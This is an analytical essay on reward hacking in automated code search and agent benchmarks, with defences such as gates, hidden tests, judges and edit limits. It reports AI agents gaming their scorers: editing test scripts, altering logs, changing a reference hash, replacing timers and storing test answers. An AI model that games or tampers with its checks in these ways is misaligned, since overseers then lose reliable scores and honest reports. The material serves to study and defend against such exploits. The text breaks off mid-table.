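Misleading partial credit occurs when a graded score ranks the worse of two imperfect programs higher, which can happen even if it always scores finished programs correctly. The permuter gave a better score to code that had lost a function call, and STOKE gave a better score to a program that always returned zero than to one that put the right answer in the wrong register. The search may then continue from the worse program. The harm is greater if somebody uses the unfinished result, as Lewis did when he passed the permuter's output to Claude.

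When some behaviour is untested, a wrong program can give the same results as a correct one on every input the scorer tries. The search then keeps whichever program it finds first, or whichever does better on another term in the score, such as speed. GenProg's web server without POST requests and the 32-bit counting instruction both won because of untested behaviour.

Sometimes the scorer detects the error but penalizes it too lightly. In STOKE's cost function and in the leap-year score, an easy gain in speed could outweigh a loss of correctness.

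Adding test inputs doesn't fix a missing check on outputs, though the problem is easy to confuse with untested behaviour. Each run of the faulty cache policy or the three-transaction schedule already contained evidence of the error, but the scorer never counted the tokens or transactions.

Finally, a candidate may be able to alter the evidence used to score it. GenProg's patch deleted the trusted output, some GPU programs replaced the timer's functions, and the self-rewriting agent changed its log. Skalse and colleagues note that other researchers call this reward tampering and distinguish it from gaming a reward without tampering. They find the distinction imprecise because a reward function could in principle be designed to rule out tampering if the effects were visible in its input state. The distinction still helps engineers see what needs repair. They can detect a full cache by counting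 the tokens, but adding another check of the same log may not expose an agent that controls what goes into it.

The kernel that returned the reference program's leftover answer doesn't fully fit any of these groups. It altered nothing, and its output passed the comparison. It most resembles the altered log, because in both cases the scorer checked evidence that no longer showed what the candidate had done.

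### What new weights can fix

Suppose a scorer ranks candidates by a weighted sum of several measurements, where every weight is positive and higher values are better. Let *p* be a correct rewrite and *q* a wrong one. If each does better than the other on some measurement, some choice of weights ranks *p* first. If *q* does at least as well on every measurement and better on one, every choice of weights ranks *q* first. If all their measurements are equal, no formula based on those measurements can rank one above the other.

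Reweighting can therefore help when partial credit is misleading or when a term that is easy to score well on outweighs correctness. It can't help when the faulty behaviour is untested, the output check is missing or the evidence has been altered, because no measurement captures what makes *q* wrong.

Weights that rank one pair of programs correctly may fail on another. In the permuter example, the harmless candidate had 50 wrong registers and the broken one was missing two instructions. If the penalty is *a* points for a wrong register and *b* for a missing instruction, the right order requires 50*a* < 2*b*, so *b* must be more than 25 times *a*. Suppose that another candidate lacks two redundant instructions, which does no harm, while a rival has 40 wrong registers because it uses the wrong variable. The right order then requires 2*b* < 40*a*, so *b* must be less than 20 times *a*. No pair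 of weights satisfies both conditions. Separating harmful differences from harmless ones takes more information than the two counts contain.

### The arithmetic of a long search

A gap in the scorer does no damage until the search finds a candidate that exploits it. If each candidate independently has a chance *e* of being an exploit, the chance of meeting at least one among *N* candidates is

1 − (1 − *e*)*ᴺ*

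The middle column below gives the result for one exploit in 1,000 candidates. The last column shows how far luck raises the best score among *N* equally good candidates above their true quality, on average, if the score contains normally distributed noise.

| Candidates scored | Chance of at least one exploit | Lead of the luckiest candidate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
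| 100 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 3.9 |

An automated search of 10,000 rewrites will almost certainly find such an exploit, while an engineer who tries ten by hand will probably never see one. A longer search can find rarer exploits. If one candidate in a million is an exploit, a run of a million candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and the permuter can try millions.

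In the audit of transaction scheduling, the exploit won 3 of 120 runs, each with 200 rounds. If every round had the same independent chance of producing it, that chance was about 1 in 7,900, and a run of 10,000 rounds would find it about 72% of the time. This estimate is rough because three wins are too few to measure the rate precisely and the rounds aren't independent. A search edits programs it already has, and a program one small edit away from an exploit is much more likely to produce one than an average program is.

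An exploit that scores far above every correct program can win the search even if it appears only once. When wrong and correct programs tie for the top score, the chance of selecting a correct one depends on how many there are of each. If 20 wrong programs pass for every correct one and all get the same score, a winner chosen at random is correct one time in 21, or about 5%.

Bug repair can be better or much worse than that. Long and Rinard ran the repair tools SPR and Prophet for 12 hours per bug and collected every patch that passed the tests. For bugs in PHP, which had 8,471 tests, 18 of the 285 passing patches from Prophet's standard search were correct, or about 1 in 16. For the other programs, whose test suites were at least ten times smaller, 7 of 2,564 were correct, or about 1 in 370. These counts pool all the bugs in each group, so bugs with many passing patches weigh more heavily.

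Prophet's ranking of patches does better than a random order. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per bug and stops at a correct one. Outside PHP, that developer would fix five bugs after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, but an average of 2.1 bugs after reading 76 in random order. With PHP's stronger tests, the order made little difference to the number of bugs fixed, which was 11 with Prophet's order and 10.4 with a random one.

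### Winners picked by luck

A search can also pick a poor program without any exploit or missing test. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and each score contains some random error. The candidate with the largest positive error wins, and on average its score is about 3.2 standard deviations too high. If the error's standard deviation is two points, the winner appears more than six points better than it is.

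This helps explain the drop in accuracy that Gideoni and colleagues found in searches for agent scaffolds, which are procedures that combine several language-model calls to answer a question. The searches chose scaffolds using the 2024 questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds on the 2025 questions. Their accuracy fell by more than ten points, compared with about five for a hand-designed majority vote. Evaluating a scaffold once typically costs $1 to $10, so such searches usually stop at about 100 answers per scaffold, including repeated attempts at the same question.

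The noise was large enough to explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it would be at least about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about five points above its true accuracy. Adding the five points that the majority vote lost, presumably because the 2025 questions were harder, gives roughly the observed drop. This estimate is rough because the noise figure comes from a majority-vote scaffold and the 50 scaffolds were not all equally good.

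When the researchers ran the winners ten times on the old questions, the winners' accuracies fell on those too. Harder questions can't explain that drop. After the extra runs, there was no longer a clear difference between independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system. One run of ShinkaEvolve had an estimated 49% chance of beating one run of independent sampling.

Repeated measurement reduces this kind of error because luck varies between measurements. It doesn't help with the false kernel timings, or with a patch that happens to pass all of GenProg's fixed tests, because those errors recur each time.

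### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a stand-in for the true reward. They call the stand-in and the true reward an unhackable pair if one never ranks two behaviours in the opposite order to the other, though either may rank them as tied. Whether a pair is unhackable depends on which behaviours the learner can choose from.

The setting is an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning that for each policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to its probabilities gives another policy in the set. Then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

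The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state:

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward and *F* is the discounted count of visits, so the reward is linear in the counts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, moving in some direction raises one and lowers the other. In an open set, a small step in that direction is always possible, and the two rewards rank the policies before and after the step in opposite orders. Allowing only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open sets.

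For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all equally. Their theorem required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward that isn't constant can only increase in one direction or the other, so any two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in reverse.

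There are only finitely many programs below a given length, so the more hopeful result applies to code search, but it offers little practical help. A scorer can give any number to any program, so one could build an unhackable proxy by copying the true ranking and turning two neighbouring ranks into a tie. However, this requires knowing the true ranking, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

A more useful example is the rule of accepting only byte-for-byte matches. A candidate scores 1 if its compiled bytes match the original's and 0 if they don't. If the goal is a program that behaves like the original, this score never ranks a wrong candidate above a correct one. Its only error is to give 0 to correct code that compiles to different bytes. The permuter's graded score is hackable on the same candidates, as the lost call shows. The pass-or-fail score is safe because it gives every near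 miss the same 0, but this also means it can't guide the search.

Leaving something out of a score can also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of them is unhackable, because cleaning one more rewarded room is worth at least as much as cleaning the ignored one. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because the reward ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A test suite that covers only one of three equally important features has the same fault.

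Even when the formula for the score is right, the scorer may run candidates in a faulty simulator. The program that landed aircraft by overflowing a number exploited such an error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a simulator as exploitable if it reverses the true order of two policies. It proves that any such case can be restated as reward hacking, but finds that conditions guaranteeing an unhackable proxy on a finite set don't guarantee a safe simulator.

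Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that unhackability is also a very strict standard. A single reversed pair violates it, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever reach the programs involved. They suggest measuring hackability by how likely a search is to encounter reversed pairs, which is close to the exploit rate *e* above.

### Goodhart's law in a set of programs

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), researchers have only recently tried to state this in precise mathematical terms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen and note that they often occur together.

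In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. In the simplest model, the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus a normally distributed error, so candidates with a high *M* tend to have a positive error as well as a high *G*. This applies directly to the agent scaffolds and to noisy timings of GPU kernels. The size of the effect is predictable if the distributions are known. For example, if *G* is normally distributed with the same variance as the error, about half of a winner's lead in *M* over the average candidate comes from *G*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

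In extremal Goodhart, the search moves into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Accuracy was a good measure of a cache policy as long as every policy kept the same number of tokens, and finishing time was a good measure of a schedule as long as it contained all 300 transactions. A single edit can take a program out of the region where the measure works. The cache exploit only required deleting five characters, so there was no gradual decline to notice. A scorer can therefore work well on every ordinary program its designer tries and still fail on the one that scores highest. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this possibility in its definition of a proxy, which must correlate with the true reward under some base policy but may diverge from it without limit in states that policy rarely or never reaches.

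Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between a measure and its goal. In one form, metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. The changed log and the deleted output file closely match this form, while GenProg's deletions fit causal Goodhart more broadly. When people write software, tests usually pass because the feature works, but GenProg could also make them pass by removing the feature.

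Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and acts with the measure in mind. Random edits have no goals, so this variant doesn't apply to the permuter, STOKE or GenProg. It could apply to a language model that can read the scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as unlikely in its experiments because the models weren't capable enough, and warns that its results might not hold for later models. The closest case here is Claude's change to the reference hash. Claude could read and edit the check, but Lewis's account doesn't establish why it changed the hash.

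### Does a stronger search always make matters worse?

Searching harder sometimes makes the result worse, and an invented example shows when. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 10 but has a true value of 0. The scorer measures every other candidate exactly, and their true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search returns the highest-scoring candidate.

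| Candidates scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

More search helps at first by finding better correct rewrites, but later it makes the result worse because it almost always finds the exploit. The score rises throughout, so the change can't be seen from the score. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the true reward can collapse suddenly while the proxy keeps rising. This doesn't always happen. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

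If the exploit scored 2 instead of 10, a long search would usually find a correct program that beats it, since the best of 1,000 correct candidates scores about 3.2. More search also helps the permuter when it leads from a misleading near miss to a full match. The claim therefore fails when a longer search can find correct programs that outscore the wrong ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a related conclusion for continuous measures. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Their results describe the limit of extreme optimisation, which a finite set of programs never reaches, but comparing the largest errors with the differences among correct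 programs is still useful there. The three-transaction schedule scored about five times as much as the best valid one, so no improvement to a valid schedule was likely to match its score.

A search can also be strengthened by considering more kinds of edit, which Long and Rinard tested by letting Prophet edit more statements in more ways. For programs other than PHP, the number of bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the search space rose from 6 to 11, but the number for which a correct patch was the first to pass fell from 5 to 2. For seven of the 11 bugs, a wrong patch passed before the correct one. For PHP, the number with a correct first patch also fell, from 10 to 4, but mainly because the search ran out of time on five of the 13 bugs. Wrong patches blocked only one more PHP bug than before. A faster computer might have solved much of the PHP problem, but for the other programs, which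 had weaker test suites, it would mostly have found the same wrong patches sooner.

Favouring the highest scorers more strongly can hurt results even without an exploit. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a version that always built on the best agent reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, while the version that sometimes chose weaker agents reached 50.0%. The published rule for choosing parents excludes agents with a perfect score. If that rule applied in the run that produced node 114, node 114 could not have passed its altered log on to descendants, but an agent with an exploit that scored slightly lower could still have passed it on.

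In the long cache-policy run, the search made progress and found an exploit at the same time. Across 621 simple programs from 13 runs, Poudel and colleagues found that programs tended to score higher when they gave more weight to the three signals used in FRC, their best policy. The rank correlation was 0.51 overall and 0.94 among the 39 programs that worked reasonably well, so selection favoured useful features. The exploit that took first place at iteration 1264 came from a different line of programs than the good policy of iteration 1073.

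Poudel and colleagues suspect that the model writing the edits contributed to the problem. They used a fairly small model with its reasoning switched off. They recommend a stronger one because it is more likely to stay within limits that the software doesn't enforce, but they did not test this. A stronger model might well leave the protected code alone, but only if the prompt specified which code was protected.

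## Designing a score that search cannot easily game

Changing a score's weights can fix it only if it already measures what is wrong with a program. Other errors require a new measurement, a different rule for using the existing measurements, or better protection of the evidence. Designers usually change the rule first because this takes almost no work.

### Gates and penalties

A penalty takes points away from a program that breaks a rule, while a gate stops the program from winning at all. Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, favors penalties. It recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because AlphaEvolve ignores a program with no score and so learns nothing from it. Even for absolute rules, the guide favors a penalty that shrinks as a program gets closer to obeying them.

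A second guide, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that AlphaEvolve may find solutions that score higher by breaking the rule, even after the penalty. It recommends raising the penalty's weight substantially and, if the problem persists, stating in the prompt that such solutions are invalid regardless of score.

How much is enough depends on what the violation earns. Suppose a correct program scores *S*ₚ, and a rule-breaking one scores *S*_q before a penalty of *w* points per unit of violation *v*. The rule-breaker wins whenever

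*w* < (*S*_q − *S*ₚ) / *v*

The cache task allowed a policy to keep 491 of 4,096 tokens. The table shows three policies under three different penalties for each token over that limit. The accuracies for the first two policies are invented, and the third is the accuracy the exploit achieved.

| Policy | Extra tokens | Accuracy | Score, *w* = 0.005 | Score, *w* = 0.01 | Score, *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
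| Keeps 491 | 0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Keeps 520 | 29 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| Keeps 4,096 | 3,605 | 95.6 | 77.6 | 59.6 | −805.7 |

At the lowest penalty weight, the policy that keeps everything ranks first. Doubling the weight prevents this, but then the policy that is 29 tokens over budget ranks first, and preventing that takes a weight about 20 times as high. Small violations are the hardest to deter with a penalty, because a program may gain a lot by breaking a rule slightly.

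If the score has a known range and violations have a minimum size, a large enough penalty weight will rank every invalid program below every valid one. Here, accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and tokens come in whole numbers, so any weight above 100 is enough. If the score has no upper limit, no finite penalty subtracted from it is safe. Google Cloud calls a score of −10,000 or −100,000 an effective penalty, which is true if that number replaces the program's score. But subtracting 10,000 from the three-transaction schedule's 21,277 would leave 11,277, still far above the 4,400 of the best valid schedules.

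A percentage cut adapts better to high scores than a fixed deduction does. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that, in training language models, a discount that grows with the reward worked better than subtracting a fixed amount, because it fell mainly on the exploits with the highest rewards. A 90% cut would lower the short schedule's score to 2,128, below those of the valid schedules. But an exploit with a score ten million times too high would still rank above them after the same cut.

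Partial credit and a gate can work together if the scorer stops adding the two kinds of points. *Variable Functioning and Its Application to Large Scale Steel Frame Design Optimization* (2022) uses three rules that Deb proposed in 2000:

1. A valid solution beats an invalid one.
2. Between two valid solutions, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Between two invalid solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

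These rules rank the cache policies in the order shown in the table, without needing a chosen weight. An invalid policy's accuracy doesn't affect its rank, so it can't make up for extra tokens. The ranking still guides the search among invalid policies, because one with 29 extra tokens ranks above one with 3,605. If there are several constraints, the scorer divides each violation by the largest seen so far for that constraint, so that none dominates because of its units.

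A search that rejects every invalid program may drop one that is a single edit away from an excellent program. STOKE avoided this by building on broken programs while keeping a separate record of the best verified one. *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) describes another option, which is to penalize rule violations very lightly at first and raise the penalty as the search goes on. This still requires a final gate that rejects invalid programs, because even the last penalty may be too small.

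Some evidence suggests that this kind of direction helps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes an AlphaEvolve search for arrangements of touching cylinders. A continuous score based on distances led to a faster and more successful search than the obvious score, which would count the touching cylinders and give minus infinity to an illegal arrangement. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), which also used AlphaEvolve, the scorer rated invalid structures by their distance from the boundary of the constraints, and working out that distance took the most creativity and knowledge of the problem. In *Let the Barbarians In*, a program that had run into a 600-second time limit finished in 2.6 seconds after a repair and became the best of its run.

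The same paper compares OpenEvolve, which has no correctness gate, with ShinkaEvolve, which builds only on correct programs. Across the 20 combinations of ten tasks and two language models, OpenEvolve had the best result in nine and ShinkaEvolve in eight. The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a gate, but it gives no sign that a strict one severely limits the search.

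A gate helps only with errors that the score detects but penalizes too lightly, so a gate built from the tests GenProg used for scoring would still have accepted its plausible patches.

### Held-out tests

Two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether hidden tests help. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. They removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them afterwards. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the remaining tests, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the test file. The researchers report only minimal improvement from the hidden tests over a language model that read the solutions.

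*SpecBench* relies on hidden tests entirely. It has 30 larger tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that each exercise one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features. If *s*_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and *s*_test the share of hidden ones, the benchmark measures

Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test

Every model got close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. On a database task, agents wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. One program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

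The results are compatible because they come from different kinds of hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible ones. A program that has memorised the visible answers will usually fail such tests, but one that solves small cases properly and returns 0 for all large ones may pass if 0 is right for most large cases in the pool. A shortcut that is wrong on 5% of the pool has a 60% chance of passing ten more tests drawn from it.

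The counts fit this explanation. Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests too. On problems with sound tests, only one hack passed them. The agent had altered the test script, but its solution was correct anyway.

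The two benchmarks also differ in program size. A model can read a contest solution from start to finish, so hidden tests added little beyond that. *SpecBench* programs can be tens of thousands of lines long. Its largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000.

In one of its cases, a search for a C compiler produced a working program of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which looked up each test program by a fingerprint of its text. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search returned the table because it ranked by visible score. A final check that ranked the two by hidden score would have chosen the working program.

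A gap can also arise without a hack. *SpecBench* calls any shortfall on the hidden tests reward hacking, but by its own count deliberate exploits are rare. Most of the gap comes from software whose parts don't work together. A small gap also proves little, because a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero.

Hidden tests must also cover behaviour that the visible ones leave out. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. It passed 83.3% of the 299 hidden tests on *SpecBench*. Nearly all its failures were on the 61 tests with invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so more tests of that kind would not have found the fault. (The 83.3% may flatter the compiler, since 150 of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used.)

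A score still needs hidden tests, even when the search can see more tests. When *SpecBench* added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a designer uses them to choose among 1,000 finalists, or changes the prompt after each look at the results, they become part of the score, and the search can overfit to them.

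### Judges that read the code

A language model can read a candidate and judge whether it does the task or exploits the scorer. It can detect a table of stored answers that passes every test. Gabor and colleagues gave the model the problem and the final solution, and had it classify the solution as a hack, a shortcut or a legitimate attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known hack but wrongly flagged one legitimate solution because it contained an adjustable parameter. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on these problems.

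These figures are based on only 12 hacks, some of them on problems with faulty or ambiguous tests. GPT-5 missed two, both involving a problem with an incorrect test case that the judge had not seen. People reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked others, so the count could be missing a hack that fooled every method.

Judges do worse on harder material. *SpecBench* cites TRACE, a collection of 517 agent runs covering 54 kinds of hack, where GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks. Gabor and colleagues expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large programs with several objectives.

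A miss is also more serious during a search than in a survey. Suppose a judge misses one exploit in six, and a search produces 20 exploits. If the misses are independent, at least one exploit gets through 97% of the time, and selection then favours it. Misses probably cluster in practice, because a judge that misses a trick once will tend to miss it in every copy. Some runs would then be safer than this estimate suggests, while in others the judge would miss almost every exploit.

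*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that uses a judge during the search. A coding agent writes each candidate, the scorer rates it, and a second agent, the judge, then inspects the code. Vesper bars any flagged candidate from becoming a parent, so a caught exploit can't fill the population with its descendants the way the three-transaction schedule did.

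The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. With GPT-5.2-Codex writing the candidates, the second agent flagged an average of 7.8% of them over two runs in one setting, and 16.6% over two runs in another where agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. When they switched the inspection off, the top score exceeded 10¹⁰. No valid packing can score above about 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's.

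That ceiling can work as well as the judge. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 after the uninspected runs, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best one found with inspection. A one-line check in the scorer would apparently have been enough for these exploits. However, a ceiling of 3 can't catch an exploit that scores 2.7, and many tasks have no known ceiling.

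Inspection also uses part of the budget. With a cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the second agent flagged nothing, and the best score was lower with inspection (2.627) than without it (2.636). With only two runs per setting, this difference could be due to chance.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from one task that more capable models hack more. *SpecBench* found smaller gaps for stronger models. Both findings can be true, since a strong model can write more complete software and also be better at finding a hole in a scorer.

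Vesper acts on the judge's verdict, which matters because warnings alone have had mixed results. In a test from an earlier version of *SpecBench*, the agent reviewed its own search history for signs of cheating, and any warning went into later prompts. The warning changed neither the score nor the choice of parents, so an exploit kept its advantage. On GPU kernels, the share of optimizations that improved only the visible score fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when each new best score triggered a review. On algorithm problems, the same trigger raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviews at random moments helped on kernels when the review rate was 15%, but not at 10% or 20%, which looks more like noise than a dependable effect.

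### Limits on what the search may edit

A language model can change a program by rewriting the whole file or by proposing scoped edits, each of which replaces one passage. In December 2025, *Let the Barbarians In* reported that full rewrites made exploits significantly more frequent and also subtler.

In the PRISM task, which places language models on GPUs, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. In Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a route, but a rewrite of the whole file left some data unsent, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. These examples show how the exploits work, but the paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how much scoped edits reduce them.

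Restricting edits to one part of a file protects the rest only if the software enforces the restriction. OpenEvolve did not enforce its markers, and the cache search changed locked code at iteration 1264. According to Poudel and colleagues, the good policy from iteration 1073 had left that code intact only by accident. Google Cloud advises comparing the code outside the editable block with the original after each edit.

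It also advises rejecting any candidate that uses certain Python features, such as `os`, which gives access to the operating system, and `inspect`, which lets a program examine itself and its surroundings. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark for speeding up real software, has a narrower check. A function can look up which code called it and take a shortcut only when the caller is the test. A genuine speed-up never needs to know its caller, so the scorer rejects newly added code that looks it up. The check parses the program and follows renamed imports, so using another name for the feature doesn't evade it. Code that was already there before the edit is exempt, since real projects have legitimate reasons to look up a caller.

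These limits protect the evidence, but they don't help when the permitted code returns a bad answer. In another task from *Let the Barbarians In*, a program had to spread the specialised parts of a language model, called experts, evenly over several GPUs. Without making a forbidden edit, it got a nearly perfect balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. The researchers fixed this by requiring the output to include at least one copy of every expert.

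Small edits can also be unsafe, as the five deleted characters in the cache policy showed, and a tight limit on edits can exclude the best program. *Let the Barbarians In* therefore recommends first removing any code that the search doesn't need to change, then starting with scoped edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety.

### A scorer that takes its own measurements

The designer can let the search edit freely if the scorer supplies everything the result depends on. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) takes this approach to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text it hasn't seen, where a lower loss means better predictions. The search may rewrite any part of the training program, including the code that measures the loss.

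A program could cheat by testing its model on easier text or on text it was trained on, by redefining the loss as half its real value, or by removing the causal mask, which prevents the model from looking at the words it is supposed to predict. When a program runs, the environment therefore overrides its choice of training text, test text and test length, replaces its loss function, and prevents changes to the mask.

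The best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the best existing one. It achieved this by storing some large matrices in a less precise format. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the loss function fixed rules out real improvements to it. They suggest that a later version could accept a new loss function after checking that it is equivalent.

A poor formula can make a score easy to game even if its measurements are protected. The search scored each program by multiplying its average time per training step by its final loss, with lower scores better. A model that guesses at random among about 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8, or 3.3 times the target of 3.28. A change that made each step four times as fast but stopped the model from learning anything would therefore improve the score. The final result has to meet the target loss, but the search could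 still use rounds on such programs. The score also leaves out the number of steps, so unless something else fixes that number, a program can improve its score by training for longer to lower its loss.

A candidate that runs in the same process as the scorer may still be able to replace the injected function, as some GPU submissions did with the timer. Running the two as separate programs, with only the output passing between them, prevents this.

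Google Cloud suggests three simpler safeguards. The scorer can run a candidate twice on the same input and reject it if the answers differ, which exposes programs that rely on luck. A program that saves its first answer and returns it again still passes this check. The scorer can also treat a run of a few microseconds as suspicious, because the program has probably stored its answers. The designer can also keep the scoring code in a file that the model never sees. This makes exploits harder to plan, but random edits can still produce them.

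A scorer that does its own calculation can still be too coarse. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited scorers that tested a condition only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the scorer checks it at every whole number. The function −sin²(π*x*) passes because it equals zero at all of them, but it is negative everywhere in between. Checking at new random points would expose it at once, but would conflict with Google Cloud's advice to fix the random seed so that scores stay comparable. A designer can keep scores comparable by fixing the points during the search, then draw new ones for the final check.

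### Attacking the scorer before the search

Weimer's rule for bug repair was to try an empty program on the tests first. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, which automates that idea for benchmarks that test AI agents. It uses coding agents to look for ways to score well without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got nearly perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

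An extended version of BenchJack repairs each flaw and attacks again. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, it reduced the share of tasks it could exploit from nearly 100% to less than 10%. These figures count only the exploits BenchJack found, so a long search may exploit more tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) addresses this by testing the repaired scorers against stronger agents that took no part in the repairs.

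A repair that blocks an exploit may also block correct programs without anyone noticing, because a rejected program simply scores badly. To catch this, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) adds a third agent, alongside the attacker and the repairer, that tries to solve the task honestly. If it can't, the repair was too strict. The ban on PyTorch functions in kernel training might have failed such a test, since it also excluded some sensible programs.

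In code search, a designer often starts with a working program, which allows an attack that takes even less work. Deleting each condition or function call in turn produces programs that are mostly wrong. If a wrong one passes every test, the tests have a gap that a search can find by making the same deletion. Programmers call this mutation testing. It finds gaps near the starting program but reveals little about gaps that only a very different program would exploit, such as an algorithm that no one has written yet.

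### Auditing the winners

The first real search may still find a new exploit, even after thorough preparation. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry. Some programs with apparently perfect scores had exploited a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. Revising the scorer until it matched the mathematical goal took more time than anything else in the project.

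An audit can start with the top-ranked program, because selection moves exploits to the top. Reading the code and recounting the output will expose many of them. If an exploit has spread to other programs, as it did in the worst transaction-scheduling run, working down the ranking is less useful than repairing the scorer and restarting the search from an ancestor that predates the exploit.

An audit meant to measure the rate of reward hacking needs a stricter method. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every run, and people checked each finding against the commands, the instructions and the scorer. An attempt counts even if it was blocked, but its purpose must be clear from the commands alone, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The researchers left 11 borderline cases out of the count but published them with the rest,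 so readers can apply a different standard.

A reader auditing long or unfamiliar code can miss a fault. But an audit can catch an exploit that nobody foresaw, and the scorer can then reject the same trick in the next run.

### The leap-year function again

In the leap-year search, the "divisible by 4" rule won on speed whether or not the tests included 1900. Another program exploits the score by storing the answers for the test years and returning "not a leap year" for every other year. A third computes leap years correctly but changes the clock to make itself look faster.

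| Safeguard | "Divisible by 4", 1900 tested | "Divisible by 4", 1900 not tested | Stored answers | Altered clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the visible tests | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
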